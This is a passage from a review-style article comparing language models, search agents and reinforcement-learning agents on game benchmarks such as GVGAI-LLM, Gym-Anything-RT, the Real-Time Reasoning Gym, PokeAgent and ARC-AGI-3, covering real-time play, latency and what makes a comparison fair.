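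Li and colleagues say *Boulderdash* is hard because its levels are large, its enemies are fast, and its boulders trap a player who digs in the wrong order. A route that is safe now may be fatal three steps later, so the player has to predict the boulders and the enemies together. This explanation is reasonable, but their supporting measurement is weak. The avatar's position did not change on 63 to 69 per cent of steps, the highest share of any game, which they attribute to moving objects and walls. Models lost every *Boulderdash* episode, and the average for lost episodes across all the games was 62 per cent, so models got stuck in *Boulderdash* only slightly more than in other games they lost.

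The zero also doesn't show which difficulty kept the models from winning. A researcher could easily test this in VGDL by removing the enemies in one version of the game and holding the boulders in place in another, then checking which change lets models win.

### How much game time one answer takes

Li and colleagues also report how long each model takes to choose a move. Most of these times are medians over a month of use through a commercial service, but the DeepSeek times are averages over ten prompts. The last column divides each time by 0.04 seconds, the time GVGAI's competition rules allow for a move.

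| Agent | Seconds per move | Game ticks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 0.04 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.05 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.80 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.37 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.82 | 696 |
| o3-mini | 35.94 | 899 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 166.00 | 4,150 |

The MCTS figure is the competition's time limit, not a measurement. Li and colleagues describe language models as two to three orders of magnitude slower, but the slowdowns in the table range from 26 times to more than 4,000 times.

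If the game kept running while a model computed its move, the slower models could not solve even the maze, where nothing moves on its own. The maze's game file ends the episode after 6,000 steps. In that time, o3-mini could give six answers and DeepSeek Reasoner one, but the shortest solution takes fifteen moves. In *Aliens*, a model would fire based on a screen hundreds of ticks old.

### Pausing the same game

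To test whether slowness holds models back, researchers can run the same game both live and paused. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and Karthik R., 2025) did this with popular games from the 1990s, giving models only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. The best models completed 0.48 per cent of the benchmark in real time and 1.6 per cent of the Lite version, in which the game pauses for each answer. The computer-vision organisation OpenCV explains that software measured progress by matching screens against YouTube walkthroughs, and that in nine of the ten games no model reached the first checkpoint.

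Pausing play tripled the score but left more than 98 per cent of the games unfinished, so in 2025 the models' slowness was only a small part of their difficulty. Models have since completed whole games under easier conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, finished *Pokémon* in 406.5 hours over two attempts, with software that helped it find paths.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested newer models in October and got a very different result. Coding agents running GPT-6 Astra built its 100 small visual games, each of which can run live, in slow motion or paused. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard, and each key may have moved by the time the click lands. Models see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest difficulty.

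| Reasoning effort | Live | 64 times slower | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 42 | 58 |
| Extra high | 9 | 57 | 75 |

At extra-high effort, the model also solved 17 per cent at a quarter of normal speed and 48 per cent at a sixteenth. More reasoning helped a lot when the game paused while the model thought, but hardly at all when the game kept running, because the extra thinking used up game time.

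Each game also has a counterpart with the same goal and controls but no need to act in real time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5 per cent of the live games and 57 per cent of the counterparts. Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, solved 1 per cent of the live games and 2 per cent of the counterparts. Removing the time pressure helps only a model that could otherwise play the game. This may be why pausing made so little difference in VideoGameBench.

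One of the researchers also tried 20 of the live games without having seen them before, and solved nine, taking an average of 2.2 minutes each. This is only a rough baseline because it comes from one player and 20 games, and nobody tested a person with the games paused. The coding agents were instructed to prevent shortcuts, such as motion so regular that a player could work out every click in advance. The 9 per cent therefore applies to games designed to require quick reactions, and a typical video game may be easier.

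### Counting frames instead of seconds

Speedrunning means finishing a game as fast as possible. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) scored models on ten games by the number of game frames they needed, in two kinds of set-up.

In the online setting, the model looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. All three models would have scored the same on a simple count of completed runs.

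*Pokémon* is turn-based, so a slow run is more likely to come from detours and lost battles than from late reactions, although Fujinuma and colleagues write that the model acts while the game runs and that this setting demands reaction speed. Claude Opus 5 had its whole team knocked out twice during its run.

In the offline setting, the model does not see the screen. It writes a list of button presses, frame by frame, and the software replays the list and reports either when the run reached the goal or that it failed. The model then edits the list, for up to 200 turns. Some agents started from scratch, and others started with a slow run that already worked.

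On the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, eight of eleven agents found their own route to the exit. Their best runs took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. Agents that started from a working run of 9,498 frames never got below 8,412, apparently because they kept making small changes to a poor route. That starting run came from GPT-5.6 Sol's online play. When the same model wrote a run offline from scratch, it finished the level roughly four to five times faster.

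Offline runs require exact timing, but the model finds that timing by trial and error. The game has no randomness, so a jump that worked at frame 600 will work there again. Offline runs therefore test planning and persistence but not reactive choice.

### A clock that counts tokens

Response times vary with the hardware and with how busy a service is, so results timed in seconds are hard to reproduce. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tokens instead. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game moves one step each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game plays a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

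The gym has three games. In *Freeway*, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In *Snake*, food appears and disappears while the snake grows and can trap itself. In *Overcooked*, the player shares a kitchen with a scripted partner. Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all based on DeepSeek models:

- The reactive agent uses V3, a model without extended reasoning, and answers at every step.
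- The planning agent uses R1, a reasoning model, which thinks across several steps and then carries out a series of moves.
- AgileThinker runs both at once. R1 plans without interruption, and near the end of each step V3 reads the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move.

Scores run from 0 to 1. With the time per step fixed at 8,000 tokens, making the games harder lowered the reactive agent's score from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting the time per step from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of *Snake*, the planning agent worked out a sound route, but the snake kept moving while the agent planned, and following the outdated route drove the snake into a wall.

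Capping R1's reasoning at a token limit did not fix this. R1 scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent, because it usually reached the limit before outputting a move.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock and got the same ranking in all three games. In *Overcooked*, AgileThinker scored 0.89, the reactive agent 0.57 and the planning agent 0.00. The clock advanced the game one step every six minutes, which is 9,000 times slower than GVGAI's clock. AgileThinker also used more computing power than its rivals because it ran two models in parallel, while each of them ran one. The experiment shows that running a fast and a slow process together is a good use of limited time, but it doesn't show whether it is also a good use of limited computation.

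### Plans and programs

A slow model can compensate by choosing several moves at once. Choosing five or ten moves per reply helped in the mazes of Jiwatode and colleagues, where nothing could interfere with the planned moves. In a game with moving enemies, every extra move relies on a prediction that may be wrong. At GVGAI's speed, o3-mini would have to plan about 900 moves ahead just to cover its thinking time.

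A program is a better kind of plan because it can check the state of the game before each move. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra to run code, its live score rose from 9 to 31 per cent. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that located the keys in the picture and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Writing a script works only if the model can specify in advance what the script should look for. In the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, R1's programs helped in *Freeway*, where a simple rule is enough, but did worse than directly chosen moves in the other two games.

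Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PillagerBench*, built a whole competition around programs. Two teams of two agents play two-minute matches in *Minecraft*, either harvesting mushrooms or cooking food for points, and they may sabotage each other. The language model writes JavaScript that controls the agents, and it writes the first program before the clock starts. Only rewriting costs match time. The expected idle time is

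response time × (number of programs per match − 1)

For o3-mini, waiting took 25.45 × 0.37, or about 9 seconds out of 120. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took 5.36 × 0.51, or about 3 seconds. The o3-mini team scored about a third fewer points (7.91 against 12.10), a larger gap than six extra seconds of waiting would normally explain. Its programs also focused more on sabotage.

PillagerBench runs in real time, but it mainly measures how well a model prepares, because the language model itself had to react little during matches. The main system, TactiCrafter, could revise its programs during a match and won 46 per cent of its matches against scripted opponents. A simpler system that wrote one program before the match and kept it unchanged throughout won 42 per cent.

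### A language model in charge of trained reflexes

Another way to divide the work is to let an RL agent handle the fast reactions. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in a two-against-two shooting game that a team wins by holding a zone for eight seconds. Four RL policies had each learned one skill: moving to the zone, fighting, defending it, or retreating to recover health. The policies act 12.5 times a second, while the language model Gemma 3 27B reads a summary of the game about twice a second and assigns one skill to each player on its team.

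The team compared this system with "flat RL", a single policy that had learned the whole game, and with a behaviour tree, a hand-written list of rules in order of priority. Each pair played 1,000 matches.

| Match-up | First side won (%) | Second side won (%) | Draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM plus RL against flat RL | 67.0 | 19.2 | 13.8 |
| Behaviour tree against flat RL | 72.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
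| Behaviour tree against LLM plus RL | 51.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |

The direct matches between the language-model system and the behaviour tree are compatible with anything from a one-point lead for the language-model system to an 11-point lead for the tree. Hösch and colleagues call the two statistically equivalent because the difference was not significant (p = 0.103), but a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equivalence. Against flat RL, the tree won 5.2 points more often than the language-model system, a gap that chance would produce only about 1 per cent of the time. Against human teams, the language-model system won 25.6 per cent of matches and the tree 13.3 per cent, although only 15 people took part.

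The large win over flat RL is not clear evidence for the language model either. Gemma received information about the whole team, while each flat RL player saw only its own surroundings. No baseline used a simple rule or random choice to pick among the same four trained skills. The prompt also required Gemma to reply instantly with two numbers and no reasoning, which let it keep up with the game but removed the slow deliberation that gives language models much of their strength in other games.

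### Learning to be on time

All these systems compensate for a model that was trained without time limits. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained a model under a time limit. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in versions of *Frogger* and *Snake* that, like the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, measure time in tokens. Their limit is far stricter than the Gym's, with as few as 50 tokens per game step.

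During training, the game kept running while the model reasoned, new observations arrived mid-reasoning, and the clock started slowly and then sped up. The table shows the reward in *Snake* as the team added these three features one by one. The unseen task is a variant of the game that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per step | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | Unseen task, 50 tokens |
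|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Clock speeds up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The first row is an important control. That model had trained on the same games for just as long, but with the game paused until it chose each move, so its collapse is not due to ignorance of *Snake*.

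Reasoning helped even under the strictest time limit. On familiar tasks, the fully trained agent beat one that had learned to act without reasoning by an average of 33 per cent. AgileThinker lost 60 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks when the time limit fell from 400 to 50 tokens, while the fully trained agent lost 18 per cent. This is compatible with the findings of Wen and colleagues, who gave much larger models at least 4,000 tokens per step. The results do not yet show that one agent can adapt to any speed, since each training run apparently ended at the speed used in its test.

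### Is speed part of the ability?

The time a model takes to act is roughly the number of tokens it writes multiplied by the time per token, which depends on the chips, the size of the model and the load on the service. Wen and colleagues measured 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's service. At that speed, an 8,000-token answer takes more than six minutes. On hardware ten times as fast, the model would make the same choice in 38 seconds, so a higher live score after such an upgrade doesn't mean that the model chooses better.

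The number of tokens, however, depends on the model. A good player thinks longer when there is time and acts at once when a car is coming, and a clock that counts tokens tests this independently of the hardware. Schneider and colleagues' training raised the reward on familiar *Snake* tasks from 0.02 to 0.85 on the fastest clock without making the model produce tokens any faster, so at least this part of speed can be learned. But a token clock does not measure the advantage of a small model that produces tokens ten times as fast as a large one. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing designs built on the same model and warn against using it to rank different models.

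Someone who wants an opponent for a live game needs the live score on the actual hardware, even if that is unfair to the model. The paused score is better for comparing how well agents choose, but it leaves out the skill of deciding when to stop thinking. Running the same game at several speeds, as Aggarwal and Welleck did, gives both scores and shows how much a faster service would help. If GPT-6 Astra takes ten seconds to answer, only 0.16 seconds of game time pass at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, about a person's reaction time. Yet the share of games it solved at that speed was still 18 percentage points lower than when the games were paused. Some of its answers probably took much longer than ten seconds, but part of the gap may also arise because the model has trouble predicting where moving things will be, which faster chips alone would not fix.

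## Results when the three kinds of agent play the same games

No language model in GVGAI-LLM won *Boulderdash*, but at least one other agent did. Li and colleagues also ran three search agents (OLETS and GVGAI's sample versions of MCTS and RHEA) and two RL agents (PPO and DQN) on their six main games, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of the three kinds. Each agent played each of a game's five levels five times, so every win rate below comes from 25 episodes. The table leaves out six weaker language models, which averaged between 0 and 15 per cent.

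| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R3.2 | OLETS | MCTS | RHEA | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aliens* | 80 | 80 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 56 |
| *Boulderdash* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Escape* | 96 | 44 | 60 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 68 | 52 | 56 | 24 | 40 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Sokoban, human-made levels | 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
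| *Zelda* | 76 | 72 | 64 | 76 | 24 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 54 | 41 | 39 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 16 | 12 |

The language model Gemini 3 Flash and the search agent OLETS each won 81 of 150 episodes. Li and colleagues write that search agents performed best overall, which is true of the group averages of 39 per cent for search, 18 for language models and 14 for RL. But several of the language models almost never won, and leaving them out would raise that group's average.

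The two leaders did well in different games. Choosing the better of the two for each game would have given an average of 67 per cent.

### Which games suited which agent

Nobody has changed these games one feature at a time to see which agents it affects, so the explanations here are interpretations.

All three search agents won every episode of *Aliens*. The game suits search because a shot hits or misses within a few moves, so even short simulations show which moves score points. Frequent points probably also explain why both RL agents had their best results in this game. Random shots sometimes hit an alien, which gives the network a reward to learn from. PPO did better in *Aliens* than seven of the nine language models.

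In *Boulderdash*, a search agent can use the simulator to see which boulder will fall, while a language model has to predict what the boulders and enemies will do from a description of the rules. But having a simulator is not enough, since RHEA had the same one as OLETS and won only one episode.

Gemini 3 Flash beat every search agent in *Escape*, probably because of the distances involved. A model that reads the map correctly can locate a distant target and plan a route to it, while MCTS learns about distant places only through random moves, which seldom reached even the key in the SpatialGame2 maze. OLETS won 68 per cent of its episodes and MCTS won none, but the results don't show whether this is because OLETS doesn't use random moves.

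A similar problem may limit search in Sokoban. A bad push can look harmless for many moves, so a simulation that stops after ten moves often ends before the mistake shows. Three language models won more than half of their episodes on the generated levels, compared with 40 per cent for MCTS. No search or RL agent won any of the human-made levels. DeepSeek-R3.2 did win episodes on them, but its wins may have come from as few as two of the five levels.

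Search may still suit Sokoban despite these zeros. Specialised Sokoban programs also work by searching, but they take far more time and use hand-written rules to recognise dead ends.

*Zelda* has a key, a locked door and monsters. OLETS won about twice as often as RHEA and three times as often as MCTS, although all three could simulate the monsters. The RL agents won almost no games, perhaps because random play rarely gets the key and then reaches the door.

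The RL scores are the least informative in the table. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every game and did no tuning. Their list of settings also omits the number of training steps, so a reader can't tell whether PPO had reached its limit or had barely started to learn.

### The choice of games and models

To choose the six games, Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini twice on each of 540 levels across all 118 games in the collection. It won 10 per cent of its runs and had no wins on 477 levels. They then ranked the games by its win rate and picked six that they describe as spanning distinct tiers of difficulty.

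Their game-by-game results don't fit that description well. In this first test, GPT-4o-mini won no runs of any of the six games, although it won every run of some others, such as *Flower* and *Surround*. The six games may therefore be harder for language models than a random selection would be. The team didn't filter the games by how search agents had done, so the selection could make search look relatively better.

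The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. The newest, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R3.2, date from late 2025. Average results on the six games had improved quickly up to then, from 3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 15 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Jiwatode and colleagues used the same engine in July 2026, but only with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The zero for language models in *Boulderdash* may therefore not hold for models released after 2025, such as GPT-6 Astra.

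### Tree search against newer models in board games

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared newer models with tree search on ten Eurogames, strategy board games where players build up resources and compete for points. All ten games wait for each player's decision.

In the main study, 12 combinations of a language model and a harness played 480 three-player matches against one another. Three programs without a language model then played 60 matches each, six per game, against two language-model opponents. One chose random moves, one followed hand-written rules of thumb, and one used ISMCTS, a version of MCTS for games with hidden information. In each simulation, ISMCTS guesses the cards it can't see, consistent with what it has seen. All three faced the same opponents from the same seats, with the same starting set-ups.

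A player's score is the percentage of opponents it finishes ahead of, with a tie counting as half. The random player scored 0.8 per cent on average. The table compares the other two programs with the highest-scoring language-model system, GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called OpenCode.

| Game | Tree search | Rules of thumb | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Splendor* | 66.7 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| *Century: Spice Road* | 66.7 | 0.0 | 87.5 |
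| *Wingspan* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| *Azul* | 75.0 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| *Harmonies* | 70.8 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| *Carcassonne* | 16.7 | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| *7 Wonders* | 16.7 | 8.3 | 75.0 |
| *The Castles of Burgundy* | 41.7 | 8.3 | 87.5 |
| *Brass: Birmingham* | 83.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| *Ark Nova* | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | 44.6 | 10.0 | 75.6 |

The language-model systems averaged 50 per cent, since they played only one another in the main study. Tree search was therefore slightly weaker than a typical system and much weaker than the best, and seven of the 12 systems had higher averages. The comparison is approximate because the programs played in separate matches, and the tree-search score in each game is based on only 12 pairings. Finishing ahead of one more opponent would raise that score by 8.3 points.

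Tree search scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in *Splendor*, *Azul* and *Brass*, but there were so few matches that those leads could easily be luck. Its failures in *Wingspan* and *Ark Nova* are too large to be luck. No obvious feature separates the games it plays well from those it plays badly. *Ark Nova* is the longest game, with a median of 473 decisions per match, but tree search also did badly in *7 Wonders*, the shortest, with 54. Hidden information doesn't explain the pattern either, because tree search did badly in *Carcassonne* but not in *Azul*, and neither game has any.

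The 44.6 per cent score is for one program with one search budget. Search agents usually play better with more search time, so a larger budget might improve the program's results in some of these games. It would probably help least where the program's simulations already lead it towards bad moves, as they may do in *Wingspan*.

### Newly invented games against trained opponents

Unlike the arena of Zhang and colleagues, which had no RL agents, gg-bench (Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests language models only against RL agents. A language model invented the benchmark's two-player games and wrote their code. RL agents then learned each game by playing against themselves before they played the tested language models.

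GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9 per cent of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31 to 36 per cent. The games were new, so the models couldn't rely on published strategy. Their opponents, RL agents trained by self-play, had played each game many times. A win rate of 36 per cent is respectable for a player that has only just been told the rules, but it is hard to interpret further without knowing how well the RL agents play, because self-play can produce anything from a beginner to a near-perfect player.

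### Pokémon battles

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with one track for battles and one for speedrunning. It ran from July to December 2025 and attracted more than 100 teams.

In a battle, each player brings a team of Pokémon, and both choose their moves at the same time. Neither knows the other's full team at the start, and chance affects many moves. The organisers gave entrants language-model players, trained RL players, and records of more than 20 million battles.

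The eight best teams in each of two rulesets, Gen 1 and the newer Gen 9, qualified for the final tournaments. Teams that had extended the organisers' RL players took 13 of the 16 places. FoulPlay, a tree-search program, took two, and an independent RL system took the remaining one. An RL-based team won the Gen 1 tournament, and FoulPlay won the Gen 9 tournament.

FoulPlay finished only eighth in the qualifying rounds for Gen 1, where hidden information matters more. Search may do worse there because it depends on guesses about that information, but one program's results in two rulesets are weak evidence for this.

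No team relying on language-model reasoning was among the leaders. The time limit may be one reason, since the organisers found the usual 60 to 90 seconds per turn too short for language models and offered a version with almost unlimited time. RL teams also had an advantage because they could start with a player already trained on millions of battles. The organisers' strongest RL players were competitive with top human players, but not superhuman.

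The battles also provide evidence on the earlier question of whether game scores add information to other tests. Karten and colleagues compared 16 language models' battle scores with their results on 49 standard benchmarks and call the two "nearly orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. This is an exaggeration, because the average size of the rank correlations was 0.45, compared with about 0.2 expected for unrelated rankings of 16 models. The most similar benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the battle scores.

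Two underlying factors account for 91 per cent of the variation in models' scores on the standard benchmarks but only 27 per cent of the variation in their battle scores. So general capability matters in battles, but a model's other results predict its battle score much less accurately than they predict a typical benchmark score.

### A race to the first badge

In the speedrunning track, the agent had to beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald* as quickly as possible while the game ran in real time. Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

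| Player | Method | Time (h:min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest human | | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, first place | Scripts from a language model, refined by RL | 0:40:13 |
| Average human | | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys | Language model in a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Organisers' own harness | Gemini 3 Flash | about 2:24:00 |

Hamburg PokéRunners came second using only PPO, with rewards for reaching milestones on the route. Karten and colleagues conclude that specialist methods beat general language models on both tracks.

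The winning entry only partly supports that conclusion, because a language model did much of the preparatory work. It broke the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each one. A neural network then learned to imitate the scripts, and RL made the network faster. During the race, the network could press buttons without waiting for a language model's output, and because it had learned from the scripts, it didn't have to discover the whole route by trial and error.

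Ranking the teams by number of actions instead of time would also have changed the order. Deepest, a team that used a language model in a harness, came fifth by time but needed 649 actions, against 1,608 for Heatz. An "action" is one output from the agent and may contain several button presses, so counting actions favours agents that send longer sequences.

Frontier models without a harness made almost no progress in this competition. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 in the *Pokémon Blue* runs of Fujinuma and colleagues, have done better, but the games and set-ups differ too much to rank Claude Opus 5 against Heatz.

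### From trained networks to coding agents in ARC-AGI-3

Different kinds of agent have led ARC-AGI-3 at different times. Before the full release, ARC Prize held a preview competition in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, to predict which actions would change the screen.

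The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen, with arrows for the actions that led from one to another. This is a kind of search, but without a simulator the agent has to try each action in the real game. Both systems explored as widely as they could to find a winning sequence, and neither had to understand the goal.

Language models did very badly at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on hidden games. Two months later, ARC Prize's community leaderboard listed nearly perfect scores on the public games for systems built on language models.

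| Date | System | Method | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | RL-trained network | 3 hidden preview games | 12.58 |
| August 2025 | Blind Squirrel | Map of observed screens | 3 hidden preview games | 6.71 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Language model | Hidden games | 0.43 |
| July 2026 | baseline1 | Coding agent with its own simulator | 25 public games | 99.0 |
| July 2026 | Retrodict | Language model that checks its rules against past play | 25 public games | 99.9 |
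| July 2026 | Tycho | Language model with an optional simulator | 25 public games | 100.0 |

The public games are easier and developers could study them, so the table does not show that language models improved from 0.43 to 100 per cent in two months. The games and rules changed after the preview, so the table also does not show that StochasticGoose would have beaten GPT-5.5 in May. The released games were also screened against random play, which should make lucky exploration less useful in them.

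GPT-6 Astra's results on hidden games, described earlier, are better evidence that language models now lead. To compare that model directly with StochasticGoose's older method, someone would have to run that method on the same games.

Tufa Labs itself has changed methods, and won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026 for The Duck, which uses a small open-weight language model to write and run Python code. Entrants in the official competition can't call GPT-6 Astra, because their programs have to run offline on a single graphics processor and finish all the games within nine hours. Under these conditions, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games in November. Language models' lead in ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends heavily on very large models.

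### Language models that write simulators and search programs

The systems near the top of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard don't fit neatly into one of the three kinds. One example is baseline1. An early version, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), writes its own simulator of the game and plans inside it, as Schema does.

GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well in Rodionov's later experiments when it only had to keep a written description of the game, so most of this success can't be credited to search.

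A language model can also write the search agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) splits such an agent into two parts. One is a general search procedure in C++, which determines what to explore and how to combine the results. The other is knowledge about a particular game, such as which moves look promising and how good a position is. The language model derives this knowledge from the game's rules. The finished program can choose moves without calling the model.

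In the Pokémon race and in this kind of program, the language model works before play starts and a faster program plays the game. A contest between finished agents does not show how much each part contributed. To measure this, researchers would have to remove or replace one part at a time, for example by giving the search procedure hand-written knowledge of the game.

### Does each kind fail on unfamiliar games?

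Julian Togelius, a New York University computer scientist who worked on GVGAI-LLM, and his colleagues argue that none of the three kinds of agent can learn a new video game as people do. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their argument. RL agents become experts at exactly what they practised, and changing the colours or positions on the screen may make them useless. Planning agents need no practice, but they need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't offer. Language models have learned mainly from text, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software built for those games.

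The paper's strongest claim is about language models. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes it as saying that when a language model faces an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure". In NYU's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of their performance on an updated game benchmark, "They absolutely suck. All of them." That assessment doesn't fit the GVGAI-LLM table, in which Gemini 3 Flash won more than half of its episodes and tied with the best search agent.

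Results since September 2026 contradict the claim more clearly, at least for games that wait for the agent to act. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with no aid beyond its own visible notes. It also solved most of the new games in Gym-Anything-RT when they paused for each answer, but fewer than a third when they ran live, even with code. "Almost certain failure" is still close to the truth for unfamiliar games that demand quick reactions, but not for unfamiliar games in general.

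A defender of the argument could reply that these games aren't really unfamiliar to the models. Battleday and colleagues suspect that models do well on newly made games because companies now train them in such a vast range of RL environments that many short games resemble something in the training data. Togelius and colleagues give a similar explanation for AI's success in programming, which they describe as a game that has clear rules and quick feedback and that models have trained on extensively.

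If this is right, a model could master many small puzzles and still fail at a game unlike any of them. But testing this requires a way to identify such games before a model plays them. Otherwise any success can count as proof that the game was familiar. Training on many games would also undermine the original explanation for failure, that language models have seen too few sequences of game states and actions.

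The objection that planning agents need a simulator has also become weaker, because coding agents can now write one, at least for turn-based grid games with exact rules. Nobody has shown that this works for a fast 3D game with hidden information. The Eurogame results suggest that even an accurate simulator does not guarantee good play, a problem that Togelius and colleagues don't emphasise. Tree search finished last in every *Wingspan* match even though the game's rules were available as a program.

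The recent evidence on RL is mixed. The language model that Schneider and colleagues trained by RL on *Snake* lost a substantial share of its reward on a variant it had not practised, but kept about 70 per cent. The model had already learned a great deal from text before it played *Snake*, so the result is weak evidence about small networks trained from scratch.

Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test, in which an AI system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store after no more practice than a person needs, perhaps tens of hours. A typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person only minutes. Success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out a small set of rules quickly, but not that it can keep improving at a large game over many hours.

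The evidence doesn't clearly show how far RL falls short of this standard. Popular Science cites an RL agent that needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, and contrasts this with people, who usually understand new mechanics in under ten hours. But this compares finishing a game with understanding its mechanics, and 37 hours is within the "tens of hours" that the proposed test allows.

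## Fair comparison: simulators, prior knowledge, practice and budgets

Li and colleagues gave their language-model, search and RL agents the same levels and the same number of runs, which they say makes the comparison consistent across models and methods. This sounds reasonable, since the scores show which agent did better on that test.

A higher score doesn't show why an agent did better. Even when agents play the same levels the same number of times, they have very different resources. Suppose all three kinds of agent reach the exit of the key maze and score 100 per cent. The search agent may have found the way by trying out moves in a simulator, the RL agent may have memorised the route in training, and the language model may have worked it out from the map.

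### What the comparison is for

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from the common view in sport that a contest is unfair if something that should not matter gives one side a large advantage. Strength, for example, is a fair advantage in weightlifting but would be unfair in chess. For game-playing programs, what should matter depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support.

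| Claim | What may differ | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| This agent is the best one to use here | Anything the user will really have, including a simulator or time for training | The game, the deadline and the cost limit |
| This agent has the more general ability | As little as possible | Information about the new game, and practice at it |
| This agent learns fastest | Starting knowledge, if the report describes it | Steps played in the real game, and the levels for practice and testing |

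A studio that wants a computer opponent for its own game has the game's code, so it can give a search agent a simulator. Taking the simulator away for the sake of fairness would mislead the studio. The studio would also want the comparison to include the strongest agent of each kind. Li and colleagues included OLETS, which won the first GVGAI contest in 2014, but Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that YOLOBOT, which picks a suitable sub-agent for each game, won four of the next seven single-player planning contests.

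A claim about general ability needs stricter conditions. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, argued in 2019 that skill at a task does not by itself measure intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

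Failures are also easy to misread. In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance (what a system does in a test) from competence (what it is capable of). A fair comparison has to allow for constraints that affect only one side's performance, such as a reply format that a language model keeps getting wrong. Canaan and colleagues, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describe the opposite mistake, in which people see a good performance and assume the competence that a person would need for it. For example, a program that beats the best Go players may be unable to play on a board of a different size.

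Canaan and colleagues list seven ways players can differ: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. They conclude that a completely fair contest between a person and a machine is impossible, because a machine that matched a person in every respect would practically have to be human. Comparing two programs is easier, because researchers can add or remove most resources and run the test again. The main exception is what a language model has learned from its training text, which researchers can make less useful but can't remove.

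### The simulator

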